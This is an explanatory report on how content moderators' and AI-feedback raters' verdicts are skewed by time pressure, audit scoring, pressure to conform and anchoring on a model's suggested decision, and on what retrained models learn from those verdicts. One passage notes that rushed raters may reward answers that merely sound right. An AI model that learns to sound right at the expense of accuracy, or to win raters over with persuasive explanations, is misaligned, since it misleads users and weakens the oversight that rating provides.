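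Staff turnover can change a policy without any reviewer changing their mind. Suppose 45% of reviewers think that a graphic but plainly fictional murder scene breaks the rules, and the company decides such cases by majority vote in panels of three. About 43% of panels will vote to block the scene, so a model trained on the results will allow it. After a year of ordinary turnover, 55% of reviewers hold the stricter view. Now about 57% of panels vote to block, and the retrained model blocks every scene of that kind. If the company has stored only the panels' verdicts, the old model will appear to have been making mistakes. If it has also kept the individual votes, it can see that reviewers were almost evenly divided both times, and that the people responsible for the policy should choose between the two rules.

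## Working conditions and the scoring of reviewers

A reviewer with six minutes per case and an expert at the next desk may read a rule differently from one with 40 seconds and nobody to ask. Reviewers whose pay or job depends on matching an auditor's answers also have a reason to favour the reading they expect the auditor to choose.

### Time pressure and distance from policy

The fullest accounts of moderation work date from the late 2010s, when Facebook relied mostly on outside contractors. Barrett (2020) interviewed former moderators for *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a New York University report. Christopher Gray, who worked in Dublin for the contractor CPL, recalled having to average 30 to 60 seconds per item, or 600 to 800 items a shift. Facebook replied that its contractors did not enforce quotas and told reviewers to take as long as they needed.

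Valera Zaicev, another Dublin moderator, first worked in Facebook's own building, where he reviewed 60 to 80 posts a day from the former Soviet republics and could ask Facebook employees who knew the region. After he moved to a building run by CPL, his target for the same kind of work rose to 350 posts a day, which left about 80 seconds per post instead of at least six minutes. His new supervisors didn't know the local slurs or terrorist groups. He says that moderators under this kind of pressure typically leave up material that perhaps should come down. If so, rushed moderators' errors are mostly posts wrongly left up, and a model trained on their verdicts becomes more lenient.

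Frequent rule changes cause another kind of error. When the actor Burt Reynolds died in 2018, fans posted a nude magazine photo of him, and moderators deleted it under the nudity rules. BuzzFeed News' *Burt's Bush And XXXTentacion's Death* (2019) reports that Facebook told the press by the next day that it would restore the photo, but took another four days to tell its outsourced moderators. The decisions they recorded in the meantime followed a rule Facebook had already changed.

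Moderators at Cognizant, another contractor, could not ask Facebook questions directly. Team leaders entered their questions in a spreadsheet, where they often went unanswered. One manager did most of the interpreting for the whole Phoenix office.

Moderators had to keep working through the queue while they waited for answers to their questions, so they made their own rules. Facebook treated mockery of a "premature" death differently from mockery of other deaths, but it had not defined the word. When Senator John McCain died of a brain tumour at 81, moderators marked jokes about his death as cruel. One moderator thought colleagues were treating all deaths as premature, including that of the singer Aretha Franklin at 76. Months later, Facebook defined a premature death as one with an external cause, such as an accident or murder. The moderators' working rule had been much stricter than Facebook's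 eventual definition, and a model trained on their decisions would have learned the stricter rule.

Sarah Roberts, a scholar of this work, told Barrett that platforms give "a mission-critical function" to their "most precarious employees". Facebook said few moderators left but would not give a figure, while anecdotal evidence suggested they rarely stayed more than a year or two. High turnover means many reviewers never saw how their colleagues settled earlier questions. Drawing on Roberts's research, *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) still describes moderators who decide in seconds and have to memorise complex rules that often change.

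Many moderators also spend hours looking at violence and abuse. In 2020 Facebook agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to a $52 million settlement with US moderators who said the work had traumatised them. It is much less clear how distress affects moderators' verdicts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that strain could bias the ratings used to train AI assistants, but concedes that direct evidence is limited.

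Conditions vary a lot. The 19 US moderators surveyed in *I've Seen Enough* (2025) averaged 4.7 hours a day sorting potentially distressing images, yet 58% earned at least $90,000 a year and 42% worked directly for a major technology company.

### Checking AI and rating its answers

Many reviewers now check decisions that software has already made. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison of Meta write in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) that automated systems decide "essentially every eligible item" in their scope unless the law requires human involvement. People increasingly sample those decisions to measure their quality. Some commercial tools work similarly, such as TrustLab's ModerateAI, described in *HateBuffer* (2025), in which software flags possible problems and moderators verify its decisions.

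There is little public evidence on how these newer jobs affect verdicts, but some of the older conditions persist. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues helped five former workers in Kenya and Nigeria use European data law to request their employment records. The contracts tied bonuses of up to 20% of monthly pay to unspecified "set targets". One worker's contract came up for renewal for a single week. The workers said labelling mistakes counted against them, but they never saw their scores or learned how the company calculated them. The five had already spoken out publicly and are not a representative sample, but their contracts are solid evidence of the terms they were offered.

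Reviewers can't learn from scores they never see, and training can't help much if a case goes to the wrong person. An industry practitioner quoted in *Think Outside the Data* (2025) said their company had assigned Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they did not understand. The resulting errors would cluster in particular dialects, where even a few can change what a model learns.

Raters of AI assistants work under some of the same pressures. The Nation (2025) describes a contractor who graded and rewrote answers for Google's AI products and spent a year classified as temporary, without paid time off. Popular Science's earlier report, *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, says that raters of Google's Bard chatbot sometimes had as little as three minutes per answer, and that some instructions said a rigorous fact check was unnecessary. Under these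 conditions, a rater will probably reward some answers for sounding right. If Google trained on such ratings, the model could learn to sound right even where its written guidelines called for accuracy.

### How a quality audit works

Companies use quality audits to find out whether reviewers are applying the rules. At Facebook's contractors in the late 2010s, an audit went roughly like this:

1. The contractor drew a sample of a moderator's finished cases.
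2. A quality auditor decided each case again.
3. The auditor compared both the verdict and the reason, which the moderator had picked from a long menu. A correct verdict with the wrong reason counted as an error.
4. The share of matches became the moderator's accuracy score. Facebook generally set its sites a goal of 98%.
5. The moderator could dispute the errors, which moderators called "getting your points back".
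6. Managers used the score in decisions about employment. Gray and another Dublin moderator say they lost their jobs because their scores had slipped to the mid-90s.

The score measures a reviewer's agreement with an auditor, not the reviewer's accuracy. Suppose each is right on 98% of yes-or-no cases, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens about 96% of the time (0.98² + 0.02²). The reviewer would therefore miss a 98% target despite being right 98% of the time. The two could reach it only by making fewer errors or by making their errors on the same cases.

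Small samples make the score even less reliable. With a perfect auditor, a reviewer whose true accuracy is 98% will still make two or more errors in about a quarter of random samples of 50, and so score 96% or lower.

Reviewers can correct some scoring mistakes by disputing them. Clifford Jeudy, a former moderator in Tampa, estimated that he got two-thirds of his "errors" overturned. For a reviewer marked wrong on twelve of 200 audited cases, overturning eight raises the score from 94% to 98%. But the points go to reviewers with the time and confidence to argue, and a colleague in Tampa said the arguments sometimes became fist fights.

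### Guessing the auditor's answer

The easiest way to raise an audit score is often to learn what the auditor thinks. Suppose an auditor checks 200 of a reviewer's cases in a month, and ten are violent scenes from novels. The reviewer correctly reads the policy as allowing all ten, but the auditor marks eight as violations. She makes two errors elsewhere. If she follows the policy, she has ten errors counted against her and scores 95%. If she marks every violent scene as a violation, she has four and scores 98%.

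The auditor's choice affects far more than the audited cases. If the auditor scores 20 reviewers who each decide 8,000 cases a month, and 5% of those 160,000 cases are violent fiction, the reviewers judge 8,000 violent scenes a month. Once they have all learned that the auditor prefers blocking, they block every one, though the auditor has looked at only 200. The policy still allows violent fiction, but reviewers now enforce an unwritten ban on it. Audit scores also rise as the habit spreads, so the change looks like an improvement in quality.

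Gray's account includes a real dispute that could have taught this kind of lesson. He deleted a photo of a limp baby with an adult's foot on its chest because he believed it showed a violent death. The auditor saw too little evidence that the baby was dead, marked the deletion as an error and had the photo restored. Either reading may have been defensible, but a moderator who lost that dispute would have good reason to leave up the next such photo, and colleagues who heard about it might do the same.

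This can happen without cynicism, because most reviewers would reasonably assume that the auditor knows the policy better than they do. Tighanimine and colleagues cite research finding that companies treat quality analysts as more authoritative than moderators, even when the moderators have relevant knowledge.

Companies can also favour conformity by choosing raters who already agree with them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts two influential 2022 projects that trained AI assistants on human ratings. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI screened raters partly by agreement. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic "did not filter workers based on agreement", though they banned a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that a varied set of ratings would be as useful as a smaller, more heavily checked one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that raters' preferences differ and that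 no true label exists to check each one against, so agreement is an especially doubtful standard for this work.

### Community Notes and the pull of consensus

The best evidence that such scoring changes people's judgments comes from volunteers who contribute to Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. They write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. In September 2022 the platform introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes.

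Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, studied ratings from before and after the change. They used the platform's own model, which predicts a rating as

μ + *hᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤ* × *gₙ*

where μ is a constant, *hᵤ* is how generously the contributor rates in general, and *iₙ* is how broadly helpful the note is. The last term captures viewpoint. It is positive when the contributor's position, *fᵤ*, and the note's position, *gₙ*, fall on the same side of the main political divide, and negative when they fall on opposite sides. The platform shows a note publicly if *iₙ* is at least 0.4, so a note needs support from both sides.

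After the change, the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the centre on average. Newcomers could explain some of this, so the researchers also followed a fixed group of 1,202 users active in both periods. The correlation between the viewpoint term and these users' ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53. In a separate comparison, raters who joined before the change moved further towards the majority than those who joined after it.

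Contributors also seem to have moved away from contentious subjects. The share of minority-side users' ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other users. At about the same time, the platform relaxed its definition of "helpful", so more notes of every kind reached that status, but the increase was about 9 points larger for notes on uncontroversial topics (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 16.1).

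Alimohammadi and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each contributor weighs an honest opinion against the penalty for disagreeing:

rating = ρ × own view + (1 − ρ) × expected consensus

The weight ρ on a contributor's own opinion runs from 0 to 1 and is lower for more controversial notes. Suppose negative ratings mean "not helpful" and positive ones mean "helpful", and a contributor privately rates a note −0.4 but expects the consensus to be +0.6. If ρ is 0.8, the contributor reports −0.2, which still matches their view that the note is not helpful. On a more controversial note with ρ at 0.5, the contributor reports +0.1, rating the note helpful while believing it is not.

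If everyone reports honestly, the platform's estimate of each note's helpfulness approaches the true value as ratings accumulate. The researchers prove that when people conform, the estimate for at least one note stays wrong no matter how many ratings arrive. The model also predicts that the minority will look smaller than it is, because people with mild minority views start to look like the majority. Some of the fall from 41.6% to 36.2% may therefore come from people who kept their opinions but stopped expressing them.

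The model assumes that people conform, so it can't be evidence that they did. It also fits one result poorly. After the change, the platform's model had 76% higher squared error when predicting the following week's ratings. If people all lean towards the same expected answer, their ratings should, if anything, become easier to predict, unless their guesses about that answer vary a great deal.

The timing is a bigger problem. The researchers use 1 October 2022 as their dividing line, and Elon Musk bought Twitter later that month. As Blackwell recounts, Musk cut half the workforce and restored more than 6,000 banned accounts. Twitter also began showing the notes to all its US users that October, and the midterm elections were in November. Any of these could have changed who rated notes and what the notes were about. Since the platform estimates everyone's position relative to everyone else's,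 an influx of new raters could shift the estimates for people who rated as before. The comparison of early and new users makes conformity more plausible but doesn't rule out these other causes.

### Scoring reviewers by consistency

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting contributors by how predictable they are, whether or not they agree with the majority. The platform would first fit its usual model and measure how far each person's ratings fall from the model's predictions. It would then refit the model, giving each person a weight of 1 / σ², where σ² is their average squared gap. If Dana's ratings are typically 0.1 away from the prediction and Eli's are 0.3 away, their weights are 100 and about 11, so Dana counts nine times as much. Dana can oppose the majority on every political note without losing weight, provided the model predicts those ratings accurately.

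On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this method cut the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 6% and the median error by 28%. But it predicts how people will rate a note, which may differ from whether the note is right. The proof that the method works best assumes honest ratings, and the researchers leave open whether using it would make people more honest. Contributors could also make their ratings count for more by voting strictly along party lines.

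Consistency is an even less reliable guide when reviewers apply a written policy. A reviewer who always believes that a fictional frame excuses a request will be consistent but wrong every time. Checking for consistency is better suited to disputes about viewpoint than to misread rules.

### From volunteers to paid reviewers

Paid reviewers have stronger reasons to conform than volunteers. A Community Notes contributor risks losing the ability to write notes, but a moderator may lose a bonus or a job. Contributors can also skip rating a controversial note, whereas a moderator usually has to decide or escalate the next item in the queue.

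Other differences, however, suggest that conformity is less of a problem for moderators. They have a written policy, so in most cases the auditor's likely answer is the correct one, and trying to match it does no harm. Reviewers also need to know what the auditor wants before they can conform to it. The Kenyan and Nigerian workers would have found that hard to learn because they never saw their scores, though they might have learned some of it from a supervisor's complaints. The pull to conform is probably strongest where reviewers see every error, know the auditor personally and often face cases that the policy leaves open.

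No published study seems to measure whether moderators or raters of AI assistants change their verdicts to match an auditor. The incentive is clear from the arithmetic and from moderators' accounts, but the size of the effect is unknown.

The closest experiment on paid decision-makers tested whether audits improve decisions. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) studied the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on veterans' claims for benefits. For years the board randomly selected 5–10% of draft opinions for a second look by staff attorneys, who wrote to the judge if they found a legal error. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the review had no appreciable effect on how often cases later came back on appeal. The board nevertheless advertised an accuracy rate of 94%, which David Ames, one of the researchers, called "an essentially arbitrary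 number" in Medical Xpress (2019).

This is strong evidence that correcting those drafts did little good, since the ones the attorneys saw were chosen at random. But the random selection was of cases rather than judges. If the prospect of an audit made every judge more careful, audited and unaudited cases would both have improved, and comparing them would not have revealed the effect.

### Why audits are still worth having

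Without audits, some reviewers would do careless work and nobody would know. Barrett cites a 2019 Bloomberg report in which moderators in Austin described colleagues who streamed films while they worked and gave the work as little attention as they could. Conscientious reviewers need checking too, since people who misread a rule usually think they are applying it correctly. An audit can also show that errors are concentrated in one office or after one update. TSPA recommends looking for such common factors before choosing a remedy, because finding errors doesn't by itself remove their cause.

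Checking reviewers' reasons as well as their verdicts is useful because reviewers can reach the same verdict for different reasons and then disagree on the next case. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) suggests that language models could read moderators' written decisions and flag vague reasoning or misunderstandings. This could make audits less dependent on one person's opinion, though reviewers might then learn to write reasons that the model won't flag.

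An audit is least able to detect a mistake that auditors and reviewers share. Agarwal and colleagues warn that auditors use the same rulebook, training and tools as the system they measure. They propose comparing the audit's figure with successful appeals, which set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. If a company removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 removals based on the original evidence, at least 4.7% were wrong by its own standard. If it had promised no more than 3%, it missed its target, unless over a third of the reversals were mistakes. This check also fails if the people who hear appeals misread the rules in the same way, because they will reject appeals that should have succeeded.

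A company could also reduce the incentive to guess by having two auditors judge each sampled case separately. A verdict would count as an error only if both auditors disagreed with it, and cases where the auditors split would go to the policy's writers. In the example of violent fiction, a second auditor who read the policy correctly would have cleared all eight of the reviewer's disputed verdicts and raised her score from 95% to 99%. This costs more per case, and it helps only if the second auditor didn't learn the job from the first.

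## The influence of the model's suggested decision

Many reviewers see the system's suggested verdict before they give their own, which can pull their judgment toward the suggestion. This effect, called anchoring, matters for policy because the suggestion often comes from the same model that the reviewers' verdicts will help retrain. If the model is too lenient about requests framed as fiction, and its suggestions make reviewers lenient too, their verdicts will reinforce the mistake they were supposed to correct.

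### Why a verdict matches the suggestion

Suppose the screen shows "allowed" beside the novelist's question about burglar alarms, and the reviewer marks it as allowed. She might have given that verdict anyway. If not, the suggestion could have changed her verdict in three ways. It may have persuaded her, by making her look again and notice how general the assistant's answer was. She may have been saving effort, because a correction means filling in another form. Or she may have thought hard about the case but anchored on "allowed", starting from that answer and giving too little weight to the reasons against it.

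When a reviewer agrees with the model's suggested decision, the stored verdict is the same whether or not the suggestion influenced them. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) points out that nobody can tell whether a recommendation influenced a person who saw it before agreeing with it.

Researchers can distinguish between explanations for why reviewers follow a model's suggestions by changing the review conditions. If good suggestions persuade reviewers, a neutral judge should prefer labels made with suggestions to labels made without them. If reviewers are saving effort, they should accept more suggestions when corrections take more work. If they are anchored, a suggestion should influence them less when they have to commit to an answer before seeing it.

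### How far suggestions move labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the total effect in a preregistered experiment, meaning that they published their plan before collecting data. They recruited 410 crowdworkers, who produced over 7,000 annotations. In the main part, people read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. They tagged each excerpt with whichever of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. Five people read each excerpt. One group worked unaided, and the others saw GPT-4's tags in one of three forms:

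- a list below the excerpt, headed "Suggested tags"
- the same list, headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- the same tags already highlighted among the answer options.

The researchers then counted how many of GPT-4's tags people had also applied.

| Annotators who applied the tag | Overlap with GPT-4, unaided | Overlap with GPT-4, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
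| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Full consensus was highest, at 38%, with pre-highlighted tags. Telling people that the tags came from an AI did not protect them from the tags' influence, since overlap with the majority was at least 81% in every group.

Next, Schroeder and colleagues treated the majority's tags as the right answers and scored GPT-4 against them. GPT-4's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against the unaided majority and 0.79 against people who had seen its tags in a list. Its answers were identical both times, so the score rose only because the tags that counted as right had changed. The score of the open model Llama 3.1 rose about as much, from 0.44 to 0.79, when people saw its suggestions instead.

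GPT-4's suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to be about. Without them, majorities of reviewers found only four excerpts in which people based their decision about vaccination on data. When reviewers could see the suggestions, majorities found 19, which made this motive appear as common as the wish to get back to normal.

Saving effort can't explain much of the suggestions' influence. People took 54 seconds per excerpt unaided and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although the assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. In the two versions that listed suggestions, people still had to select every tag themselves, so ignoring the list would have been less work.

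Persuasion is harder to rule out. Keeping 20 themes in mind is difficult, and a list may remind people of some that do apply. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), for example, a language model found a clue that annotators had missed, an Italian speaker's remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian". Some of the 15 extra excerpts may therefore really be about data. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent set of right answers, so they could show how much the labels changed but not whether they became more or less accurate.

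A model's suggestions can influence experts too. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy specialists to assign 20 topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each specialist worked on one interview unaided and on another with GPT-4's topics highlighted. Their average agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rose from 43.9% unaided to 71.5% with the highlighted topics. Agreement rose for every specialist and every interview, but the increase ranged from 9 points on one interview to 48 on another.

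The specialists also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96, so they may well have been saving effort. Choi and colleagues report an extremely small p-value for the difference in agreement, but their test treats 176 paragraphs as independent evidence when they came from only four people, so the result is convincing about the direction of the effect but not its size.

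In an earlier stage of the same study, two of the specialists drew up a list of topics with GPT-4's help and ended with 12, while the other two worked unaided and ended with 27. GPT-4 had missed five topics, including policing and surveillance, out of the 20 that all four later agreed on. A reviewer who works from a model's list of likely violations could similarly overlook a new kind of harm.

### Tests of effort, persuasion and order

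*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the effort of correcting an AI affects how people review its output. The 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures, so they knew which were wrong. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, and the other half also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A small bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics.

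Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit, but only 31% of those that broke the rules on what counts as a valid figure. Deference can't fully explain the difference, because 79% of people rejected a correct figure on another table that required knowledge of the rules. They found the rules hard, so a suggested verdict that misreads a policy will probably get past more reviewers than one that misreads the conversation.

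The best test of whether good suggestions persuade reviewers is an older study of grammar. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) had five trained students label the grammar of 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student corrected a draft by another student, and two others each corrected a draft by a different computer program. None of them knew where the drafts came from. A student who had not yet worked on the sentence then ranked the corrected versions wherever they differed, also without knowing their origin. These judges preferred the version that began with a human draft in 57% to 64% of the differences, depending on the program and the type of label, though the smallest of the six preferences could be due to chance. The students had therefore approved answers from the programs that a fresh reader thought worse, and persuasion by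 good suggestions doesn't explain that.

Each program also scored best against the answers that students had made by correcting its own drafts. One program, Turbo, got 82% of words right by the fully human standard and 89% by the standard based on its own drafts. It got 84% by the standard based on the other program's drafts, because the two programs shared some tendencies. Language models may share tendencies too. In the New York experiment, GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than either agreed with unaided people. Testing one model on verdicts that reviewers gave while looking at another model's suggestions is therefore not a fully independent check.

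*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) is the most informative study of whether it matters when reviewers see the model's suggestion. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An AI tool gave a confidence score for every finding and displayed a red flag if the score was at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the tool's output along with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing the output and could then revise them.

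When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had judged first. The gap was wider near the threshold, where the flag was most likely to make the difference:

| AI's confidence | Reported, AI shown first | Reported, own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59% (no flag) | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% (flag) | 48% | 40% |

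The share reported more than doubled at the threshold among those who saw the AI's output first, although a few points of confidence should make little difference to what is visible in an X-ray. The share also rose among those who judged before seeing the output, who seldom changed their minds, so part of the jump probably reflects which X-rays happened to fall on each side of the threshold.

The radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's changed only 5% of the diagnoses on which the two disagreed. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they probably rejected some good advice. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first did slightly better when it was right and slightly worse when it was wrong. Both groups took about the same time per X-ray.

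The difference between the groups came almost entirely from findings that were not life-threatening and findings on which radiologists often disagree. If reviewers of AI conversations behave the same way, suggestions will mostly affect verdicts on less serious cases and on the borderline cases that determine a policy's cut-off. They will hardly affect verdicts on obvious bomb-making requests.

### A model of copying

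A simple model turns these figures into an estimate of how strong the influence is. Suppose a share *a* of verdicts copies the suggestion, and reviewers decide the rest as if they had never seen it. If *u* is their unaided agreement with the model, their agreement once they see its suggestions is

agreement = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

For Choi and colleagues' specialists, *u* is 0.439 and the agreement with suggestions is 0.715. Solving for *a* gives (0.715 − 0.439) / (1 − 0.439), or about 0.49, as if the specialists had copied about half of their labels. These figures are kappas, not percentages, but the formula still works as long as chance agreement is the same with and without suggestions.

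The model makes several assumptions:

- Each verdict is either a pure copy or fully independent.
- Reviewers copy wrong suggestions as readily as right ones.
- They copy easy and hard cases equally often.
- The aided and unaided cases are otherwise alike.

All four are doubtful. A safer reading of the 0.49 is that about half of the disagreement with the model disappeared when the specialists could see its answers. That is true whatever the reason, even if GPT-4 persuaded them with good suggestions every time.

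Alternatively, people may average their own judgment with the suggestion. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) models this with an "anchor weight", which applies only when the person sees the AI's recommendation before deciding. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured a similar weight among pathology experts, who made estimates from tissue samples with and without AI advice. On average they moved 51% of the way from their own estimate to the AI's, and they moved further under time pressure. The 51% is close to the 0.49 only by coincidence, since the two numbers measure different things. A weight of one half isn't necessarily a mistake, because when two estimates are about equally good, their average is usually better than either.

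Averaging changes how a policy is applied near the cut-off, while copying also changes verdicts in glaring cases. Suppose the model suggests a severity of 4 on the ten-point scale, where the cut-off is 6. A reviewer who would have said 7 and gives the suggestion half the weight arrives at 5.5 and allows the case. One who would have said 9 arrives at 6.5 and still finds a violation. The radiologists' behaviour fits averaging better, because the flags had little influence on findings that are easy to judge.

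### Majority votes and agreement rates

Majority voting can't remove the influence of the model's suggestion when it sways every reviewer on a panel, just as it can't correct a misreading that most of them share. Suppose reviewers are right 80% of the time unaided and copy the model's suggestion in 49% of their verdicts. When the suggestion is wrong, a reviewer can be right only by not copying it, which gives each a 0.51 × 0.8, or 41%, chance of being right, so the majority will usually be wrong.

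| | Right when the suggestion is right | Right when the suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, unaided | 80% | 80% |
| One reviewer, with suggestion | 90% | 41% |
| Panel of three, unaided | 90% | 90% |
| Panel of three, with suggestion | 97% | 36% |

With a wrong suggestion on the screen, three reviewers do worse than one.

The damage is easy to miss because average accuracy may improve. If the model's suggestions are right 90% of the time, the panel's accuracy rises from about 90% to 91%, but cases that the model got wrong now account for 71% of the panel's errors, up from 10%. If the model's mistakes cluster in one type of request, such as fiction, the panel's majority verdicts on those requests will follow the model's existing rule, and a model retrained on the verdicts will keep that rule.

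This example overstates the accuracy of unaided reviewers, because people and models often find the same cases hard. It also assumes that reviewers copy the model's suggested decision independently of one another. But any influence strong enough to lower each reviewer's accuracy below one half will have the same effect.

Copying the model's suggestions also inflates agreement rates. A company may be reassured when reviewers confirm 90% of its model's suggestions. But if they copy 49% of their verdicts, their unaided agreement would be (0.90 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 80%, so the true disagreement rate is twice what the company sees. Even if reviewers would agree with a model only half the time on their own, the company would see about 75% agreement. Meta's planned comparison of new AI systems with its most experienced reviewers is informative only if the reviewers give their verdicts without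 seeing the system's answers.

Seeing the model's suggestion first also raises agreement among reviewers. Fleiss' kappa was 0.55 for the radiologists who saw the AI's output first and 0.49 for those who judged first. In a quality audit, an auditor who saw the same suggestion as the reviewer would likewise be more likely to agree with the reviewer.

### Reviewers who override suggestions

Some studies have found people to be much more independent than this. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, asked 21 German students to judge whether tweets supported or opposed measures against the pandemic. One group saw no suggestions, a second saw suggestions from a fixed model, and a third saw suggestions from a model that the researchers retrained as the students worked. Students with the fixed model accepted 73% of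 its suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, and those with the retrained model accepted 68% and then 69%. The researchers concluded that the students had remained critical.

The stable rate is good evidence that trust in the model didn't build up, at least over two rounds of 100 tweets. It is weaker evidence on whether the suggestions influenced the students from the start, since a constant influence would also produce a constant rate. The researchers had also removed one student who accepted almost every suggestion, spending less than a second per tweet. This was reasonable for their dataset, but it excluded the clearest case of someone saving effort.

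The suggestions made students' labels more accurate on tweets that experts had already labelled, where the researchers could check them. Students were right 71% of the time unaided and 91% with the fixed model. But the researchers had trained the model on those experts' labels, and its suggestions for the test tweets were 97% correct. With suggestions that good, persuasion, effort saving and anchoring would all improve accuracy, so the result doesn't show which of them influenced the students.

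Stronger evidence comes from the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. Starting in August 2016, its call workers could see a risk score from 1 to 20, but a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores shown and the workers' decisions.

The workers used the tool but also relied on their own judgment. They investigated 58% of the highest-risk referrals before it arrived and 71% afterwards. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, and around 30% of the rest. These choices seem to have been good, since over half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated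 families in that range.

Workers found it harder to override scores that were too high. The tool labelled the riskiest referrals "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Workers investigated 66% of all referrals with this label and 57% of those given it by mistake, so they could often tell something was wrong. Still, 57% is well above the overall investigation rate of about 45%, though many of the mislabelled referrals were probably fairly risky.

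De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons the workers did so well. They could look up the original records, which were correct even when the score was not, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A moderator with 40 seconds per post has no time to look anything up, and a reviewer who has seen a suggested verdict on every case since the first day has never learned to decide without one. The researchers could not say whether workers hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

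People can also rely on AI too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI contradicted a person's initial answer, the person switched only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and 20% of the time if it was wrong. People could tell good advice from bad, but not well. Collecting the human and AI judgments separately, and asking a second person to settle disagreements, was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

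These results are compatible with strong anchoring. People tend to stay near whichever answer came first, their own or the AI's. Confirming or correcting a verdict already on the screen is more like seeing the AI's answer first.

Reviewers' expertise and motivation also affect how much they rely on the model's suggestion. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias (relying too much on automated output) and four that did not. All four negative studies tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the positive ones tested crowdworkers who had no stake in the task, and the evidence for the bias was much weaker where experts did their real job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

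### Hints for professional video reviewers

*Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research for the claim that content moderators rely too much on algorithmic suggestions. The most direct evidence on professionals is more reassuring, though it comes from a company assessing its own tool. *A human-ML collaboration framework for improving video content reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that Google built for reviewers on a large video platform. These reviewers have limited time per video and hundreds of detailed policies to apply. The system marks stretches of video that may break a particular policy, and reviewers can accept or reject each mark. Their labels then become training data for the model that produces the marks.

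Deodhar and colleagues saw little sign of automation bias. Reviewers accepted 35% of the hints, close to the 40% the system was designed to get right. Of the violations they marked, 56% did not overlap with any hint, so they were still looking for violations on their own.

The acceptance rate is weaker evidence than it looks. If 400 of 1,000 hints are right, careful reviewers might accept 350 of those 400. But reviewers who accepted 35% of hints at random would also accept 350, and 210 of those would be wrong. The stronger evidence is that reviewers' final decisions moved closer to those of a separate group of experts, who had no fixed productivity targets. But the researchers describe these experts as "looking beyond ML-hints", which suggests that they may have seen the hints too. The researchers took more care when evaluating the model itself, and measured its improvement on labels that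 people had produced without the marked segments.

The hints also affected which rules reviewers enforced most thoroughly. When Google expanded the hints from two policies on violence to nine, reviewers found 35% more of the violent violations that the experts had found. How strictly a platform enforces a rule can therefore depend on whether its engineers have built a hint for it, even though the written policy gives every rule the same force.

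For AI assistants, the closest evidence concerns people who check whether a model's statements are true. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways an AI assistant could help these raters. When the screen showed the assistant's overall judgment together with either its confidence or its evidence and reasoning, raters tended to rely on it too much, meaning that its wrong answers made them do worse than they did unaided. So an explanation may make a wrong verdict more convincing rather than easier to resist. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns that raters might always defer to an answer that comes with a persuasive explanation. No published experiment seems to have measured the effect on reviewers who decide whether a conversation with an assistant broke the rules.

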